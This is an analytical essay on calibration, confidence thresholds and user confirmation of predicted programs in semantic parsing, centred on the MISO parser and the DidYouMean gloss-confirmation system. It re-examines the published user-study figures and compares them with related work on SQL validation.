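One conclusion of Stengel-Eskin's talk is that "calibration enables thresholding". This is true of a threshold computed from how bad each kind of error is, which is only right if the confidences are true probabilities. A tuned threshold depends only on the order of the confidences. If all of MISO's confidences were squared, so that 0.40 became 0.16, calibration would suffer, but a threshold of 0.16 would execute exactly the programs that 0.40 did before. The break-even threshold of 0.9 would newly exclude programs whose original confidence was between 0.9 and 0.95.

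The results of the 0.40 threshold depend on how well MISO's confidence ranks correct programs above incorrect ones, which ECE doesn't measure. Ramachandran and Sarawagi found that the product of token probabilities ranks Spider queries better than the minimum does, which suggests that a different confidence score might have made the threshold more effective.

The preprint also contains the stronger claim that a rational threshold is impossible if accuracy does not rise steadily with confidence, as with BART-large's tokens. This is a ranking problem that makes a single cutoff fail, but "impossible" is too strong. A developer who has measured accuracy in each range of confidence can still execute programs in the ranges where accuracy is high enough and refuse the rest.

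In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) found that calibration and ranking can differ widely for models that answer questions about tabular data directly, without writing a program. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the TableBench benchmark, where it answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly.

| Source of the confidence score | ECE | AUC |
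|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 31.6 | 0.756 |
| Model asked afterwards whether its answer is correct | 17.9 | 0.423 |
| Agreement across four formats of the table | 13.2 | 0.794 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 10.5 | 0.814 |

Confidence scores obtained by asking the model after it answered had a much lower ECE than the confidence it stated with the answer, but their AUC was below 0.5, the level expected by chance. Although these scores were better calibrated, a threshold on them would tend to keep wrong answers and reject right ones.

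Calibration still has some value when confidence ranks answers poorly. On questions about Wikipedia tables, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 69% of its answers were right. With penalties of 9 for a wrong answer and 1 for refusing a right one, a system that acted on these confidences would give nearly every answer and lose about 2.8 per question. Voss found that standard recalibration reduced Llama's ECE from 31.5 to below 5 but left its AUC at 0.518. Because the recalibrated confidences barely separate right answers from wrong ones, they must mostly lie near 0.69. The system would then refuse almost everything, which would reduce the loss to about 0.7 per question but leave a system nobody would want to use.

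Abstention needs additional information that improves the ranking to be useful. When Voss included the size of the table and the complexity of the question in the recalibration, the AUC rose to 0.619. Agreement across formats helped more. Voss gave the models the same table as Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, and accuracy was above 85% when all four answers agreed and below 40% when fewer than three did. By the break-even formula, 85% accuracy justifies answering if a wrong answer is up to about five times as bad as a needless refusal.

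When the ranking is good, calibration also lets a developer change how heavily different errors count without tuning the threshold again. A calibrated parser could use a threshold of 0.9 for invitations and 0.5 for calendar searches, whereas an uncalibrated parser would need separate labelled examples to set each one.

### What counts as safe

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme define safety as rejecting unsuccessful programs before executing them. They call this strict for a digital assistant but justify it with the example of robots.

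The definition of risk treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose one system executes ten wrong calendar searches and another sends five wrong invitations, out of the same number of executed programs. The second system has half the risk. But if a wrong search does 1 unit of harm and a wrong invitation does 9, the second system does 45 units of harm and the first does 10. Exact match adds to the problem by counting some correct programs as unsafe.

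The paper's measures count a refusal as perfectly safe, however much harm it does. If a system refuses the request "Please set an alarm for 8am", an example from the talk, it loses only usability by these measures, even if the user then misses a flight. Coverage and risk are therefore useful for comparing ways of filtering the same programs, but they capture little of the harm a system would do in use. Measuring that harm would require a penalty for each kind of action.

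### The simulated annotator

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also applied thresholds to single tokens, this time to help annotators. Whenever developers add functions to an assistant, experts have to write programs for new training examples. A parser can save them time by suggesting programs, but people tend to accept automatic suggestions too readily. The researchers therefore proposed alerting the annotator only at tokens where the parser's confidence is low.

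They had no access to expert annotators, so they simulated one with the dataset's reference programs:

1. MISO outputs a program token by token for as long as its confidence stays above the threshold.
2. When a token falls below it, the simulation compares all the earlier tokens with the reference program.
3. If they differ, the program has already gone wrong and counts as incorrect.
4. If they match, the simulation replaces the doubtful token with the one from the reference program, and MISO continues from there.

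In the preprint, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme report that help on 2.2% of tokens raised MISO's exact-match accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, from 78.9%. That gain removes almost half of its errors. In 85.6% of the cases where the parser got help, the right token was among its five most probable candidates, so a real annotator could have picked it from a short list.

They plot the results for thresholds at intervals of 0.1, but the text does not give the threshold for these three figures, and the conference paper omits the figures. Raising the threshold increased both accuracy and interruptions, slowly at first and then steeply, because most tokens have a confidence close to 1. The top-five list was least useful at low thresholds. The least confident predictions often came from misspelled or unusual requests, where the right token was rarely among the candidates.

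The figure of 2.2% of tokens also understates how often an annotator would have to step in. If programs averaged 40 tokens, that would be nearly one intervention per program. About 11.5% of programs were still wrong at the end. Each contained a mistake that MISO had not flagged, so an annotator who looks only at flagged tokens would miss it.

The simulated annotator always supplies the right token. Real annotators make mistakes, and the authors warn that they might come to rely on the list and choose from it even when the right token is missing. The simulation is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it abandons a program that contains an earlier mistake, whereas a person who noticed the mistake on reaching a doubtful token could go back and correct it. The experiment did not measure time, so it does not show how much faster choosing from a list is than typing, or whether stopping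 at doubtful tokens is any quicker than reading through a finished program and correcting it.

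## Asking the user to confirm a doubtful program

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's conference paper introduces DidYouMean, a system that asks the user about a doubtful program instead of refusing it. Most people who use a calendar assistant can't read Lisp, so the system shows them a gloss, an English paraphrase generated from the program.

In the 2024 talk, Stengel-Eskin took two requests through the system. MISO parsed "Do I have anything going on tonight?" with a confidence of 0.98, and the system executed the program without asking. For "Do I have any things that end at EOD on Sat?" the confidence was only 0.012. In such a case the system proceeds as follows:

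1. A second model, based on BART-large, writes several candidate glosses of the predicted program.
2. For each gloss, MISO computes how probable the predicted program would be if the user had typed the gloss instead. The system keeps the gloss with the highest probability.
3. The user sees the gloss next to the original request. Here it reads "Do I have anything on Saturday that ends at the end of the day?"
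4. If the user rejects the gloss, the system does not execute the program. If the user accepts it, the system either executes the program or first parses the gloss and executes the result of that instead.

The researchers trained the glossing model on SMCalFlow in reverse, with the program and the previous dialogue turn as input and the user's request as output. To choose a model, they glossed the test set's reference programs with two sizes each of T5 and BART, parsed the glosses with MISO, and counted how often MISO recovered the reference program. BART-large did best. MISO parsed the glosses from all four models more accurately than the users' own requests, partly because the glosses were generated from the correct programs and so contained some information about the answer. The researchers also suspect that a model trained on many people's requests evens out individual quirks of wording.

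Step 2 makes sense because a gloss that MISO parses back into the program probably describes it. But the step relies on the same parser whose output is in doubt. If MISO misunderstands a phrase in the user's request, a gloss that repeats the phrase may be the one that makes the wrong program most probable. The user would then see roughly their own words and accept the wrong program.

### The user study

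Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme tested the system on 100 of MISO's predictions from the SMCalFlow validation set. To get a sample with plenty of mistakes, they used only predictions with a confidence below 0.6, taking ten from each of ten equal bins. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw the dialogue, the request and the gloss, and judged whether the gloss matched what the user meant. Three workers judged each example, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 79% of the examples. Workers earned $0.05 per example, or roughly $16 an hour, which implies about 11 seconds per judgement.

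The workers accepted 68 glosses and rejected 32. The table compares the results with those from executing every program and from using the tuned threshold of 0.40.

| System | Coverage | Risk | Wrong programs executed | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute everything | 1.00 | 0.67 | 67 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Threshold | 0.32 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Confirmed | 0.68 | 0.54 | 37 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
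| Confirmed and re-parsed | 0.68 | 0.41 | 28 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The paper's headline figures come from this table. The threshold reduces wrong executions by 76%, from 67 to 16, and confirmation with re-parsing reduces them by 58%, to 28. The "36%" improvement in usability over the threshold is a rise of 36 percentage points in coverage, which more than doubles from 0.32 to 0.68.

The threshold's coverage is low mostly because of how the programs were sampled. Each bin is 0.06 wide, so three of the ten lie entirely above 0.40, and 30 of the 32 programs that passed the threshold came from those three. Coverage would be much higher in real use. Only a third of MISO's programs on the SMCalFlow test set had a confidence below 0.86, so at least two thirds would pass a threshold of 0.40 and be executed.

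The even sampling also allows a rough check of MISO's calibration. The sample's average confidence should be about 0.30, and 33 of the 100 programs were correct. For the 32 programs above the threshold, the average should be about 0.50, and 16 were correct. MISO's confidence was about right, but the threshold was still of limited use on programs this doubtful, because it rejected 17 of the 33 correct ones.

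The threshold of 0.40 was not the best one for these 100 programs, because executing everything has a slightly higher F1 (0.496 against 0.492 before rounding). Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme argue that no threshold could have had a higher F1, which is true of the full validation set, on which they tuned theirs. For a perfectly calibrated parser with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the best threshold would be about 0.28, with an F1 of about 0.56. Confirmation would probably still have had a higher F1 than the best threshold, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

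### How much a user's approval tells the system

The published figures also show how users treated correct and incorrect programs, although the paper does not give this breakdown:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 31 | 2 |
| Incorrect programs | 37 | 30 |

Users' rejections were more reliable than their acceptances. Of the 32 programs they rejected, 30 were wrong, but they also accepted 55% of the incorrect programs. Only 46% of the accepted programs were correct, compared with 33% of the whole sample.

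Compared with the threshold, confirmation without re-parsing executed 15 more correct programs and 21 more wrong ones, which is an improvement only if executing a wrong program is less than about 0.7 times as bad as refusing a correct one. With re-parsing, confirmation executed 24 more correct programs and 12 more wrong ones than the threshold, which is an improvement as long as executing a wrong program is less than twice as bad as refusing a correct one.

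The earlier calculation assumed that users always answer correctly, which made asking the best choice at any confidence between 0.2 and about 0.98. If users instead accept 55% of wrong programs and reject 6% of correct ones, as they did here, then with the other assumptions unchanged, asking is best only between about 0.87 and 0.94. Below that range, the system should refuse without asking. These error rates come from programs with a confidence below 0.6 and may differ for more confident ones, but the example shows that users' mistakes can make asking much less useful.

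The users may not have been at fault in all 37 acceptances. Exact match may have counted some programs as wrong that would have done the right thing. In other cases the gloss may have matched the request but not the program. The study's design could also have raised or lowered the error rate. The workers were judging other people's requests, which they may have misunderstood, but a majority of three is less prone to slips than a single user.

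### What re-parsing contributes

Parsing the accepted glosses again gave 40 correct programs, more than the 33 in the entire original sample. Recall measured against those 33 would be above 1, so the F1 of 0.66 can't be based on that total. The two F scores in the last row of the table fit only if 53 of the 100 glosses led to the correct program.

If so, parsing all 100 glosses without asking anyone would have given an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.66 with the users' help. The users' answers would still have made the system safer, with 28 wrong executions instead of 47 and an F0.5 of 0.62 instead of 0.58. But the gain in F1 would have come from rewording the request rather than from asking the user. The study did not test this directly by re-parsing without confirmation.

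The figure of 53 also implies that 13 of the 32 rejected glosses led to the correct program, even though most of the workers who saw them thought they did not match the request.

Re-parsing may help because the glossing model has learned to write the kind of request people usually make. Given a slightly faulty program, it may write the closest normal request, which MISO then parses correctly. This would also explain why users accept so many wrong programs, since the gloss would be closer to what they want than to what the program does. If so, it is better to execute the re-parsed program, although the user has never seen a description of it.

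### Choosing from a list

In a second study, the researchers tested whether users could do more than accept or reject a single gloss. They again took 100 validation examples, this time spread evenly over confidences from 0 to 1. For each example, they listed programs sampled from MISO until the confidences summed to more than 0.85 or the list had ten programs. One worker per example saw the glosses with their confidence scores and picked one, or rewrote the request if none was right. MISO then parsed the chosen or rewritten text.

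Workers rewrote 7 requests and chose from the list for the other 93. MISO's original programs were right for 54 of these 93 and wrong for 39. The workers' choices corrected five of the wrong programs but replaced four of the correct ones with wrong ones, a net gain of one. Workers did worst at medium confidence, where the list often contained several glosses that looked like paraphrases of each other but belonged to different programs. At high confidence, the list had only one or two options, and workers generally chose well.

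Choosing also took more than twice as long as answering yes or no, at about 25 seconds per example (based on $0.11 per example at the same hourly pay). The authors concluded that accepting or rejecting a gloss is the more promising approach. The two studies used different samples and numbers of judges, so they are not a controlled comparison, but a net gain of one program is small for the extra time.

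This study is also a reason to be cautious about re-parsing. MISO also re-parsed the chosen glosses here, but only 5 of 39 wrong programs became correct. In the first study, the figure of 53 would mean that at least 20 of 67 wrong programs became correct. The difference may come from how the system selected the glosses, or from chance in two small samples.

### Why glosses hide mistakes

A neural model may write a gloss that includes details not in the program or omits some that are. Even an accurate gloss may fit more than one program, because English is often less precise than code. For example, either of the two competing queries for the Spider question about "the number of different series names and contents" could have that same sentence as its gloss, so a user who accepted it would not have chosen between them.

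Better glossing can solve the first problem. In *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used hand-written rules to turn each program and its results into a small grammar. Every sentence the grammar allows should be a true description, and a language model picks the most fluent one. The researchers wrote the 187 rules needed to cover SMCalFlow's calendar queries in a matter of hours. Human judges found 91.6% of the responses truthful, compared with 82.2% when the same language model wrote freely. The dataset's own responses scored 92.3%, so the remaining errors may mostly reflect bad data and mistakes by the judges.

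These responses describe what a program found after running, whereas DidYouMean has to describe a program before it runs. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme say their method could use such a grammar. But a truthful description can still leave things out. When asked whether there were any events last March, Fang and colleagues' system replied "Looks like it", while the dataset's response named the event and its date. Such an omission would be a serious flaw when asking for confirmation, because a user can't notice a wrong date if the gloss doesn't mention it.

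Recent work on SQL suggests that the problem persists with much stronger models. Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, had GPT-5.6 Sol translate 305 generated queries back into questions and rate how similar they were to the original questions. This is DidYouMean's procedure with a language model in place of the user. The check caught only 43 of the 243 incorrect queries, and 89 of those it missed got the highest similarity score.

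### Asking about one part at a time

A system can instead ask about the specific part of the program that is in doubt. In *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019), the parser builds an SQL query piece by piece and asks the user a yes-or-no question whenever the probability of a piece falls below a threshold. A typical question is whether the system needs to return information about the column "place". If the user says no, the parser rules out that column and proposes the next most probable one. The user's answer can therefore lead to a correct program, whereas a rejection in DidYouMean only stops a wrong one.

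Yao and colleagues first simulated users who answered according to the reference query, then tried the system with three graduate students who knew little SQL. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right result for two parsers on WikiSQL, a dataset of simple questions about single tables.

| Parser | No questions | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLNet | 66.0 | 81.0 | 71.7 |
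| SQLova | 89.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 |

Real users improved SQLNet by only about a third as much as simulated users did, and they made SQLova slightly worse, mainly because they did not always understand the questions they were supposed to be asking. When the students could see the table's contents and the reference query beforehand, SQLova reached 93.7%. People with requests of their own might therefore do better than the students, and perhaps better than the workers who judged DidYouMean's glosses. The gap between real and simulated users is also a reason to discount the results of Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's simulated annotator.

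Zhang and colleagues offer more recent evidence for checking programs in parts. They gave each of 20 students who had taken a database course two generated SQL queries, one whole and one divided into blocks. Each block came with a description of what it ought to do, written by a language model that had not seen the block's code, so the students compared the code with a separate statement of its purpose rather than a paraphrase of the code.

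The students caught the error in 4 of 11 checks of an incorrect whole query, and in 10 of 11 with blocks. They accepted the correct queries in all six checks under each condition. They missed 64% of the errors in whole queries, which is close to the 55% of wrong programs that users accepted in the DidYouMean study, although these students could read the code.

The numbers are small, and checking was slow. The median time for an incorrect query was 931 seconds with blocks and 486 seconds without, partly because the students had to judge every block even after finding a mistake. Spending that long may be worthwhile for a complicated business report but not for a question about Saturday's events. Checking also requires users who know SQL. In the user study reported in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), even SQL-literate people who used a language model spent their time checking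 whether its queries matched their intent.

Stengel-Eskin's later work on confidence deals with general-purpose language models. One example is LACIE (2024), a training method that Stengel-Eskin describes as using insights from pragmatics to calibrate explicit and implicit expressions of confidence. Another, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), is about the confidence that models state in words.
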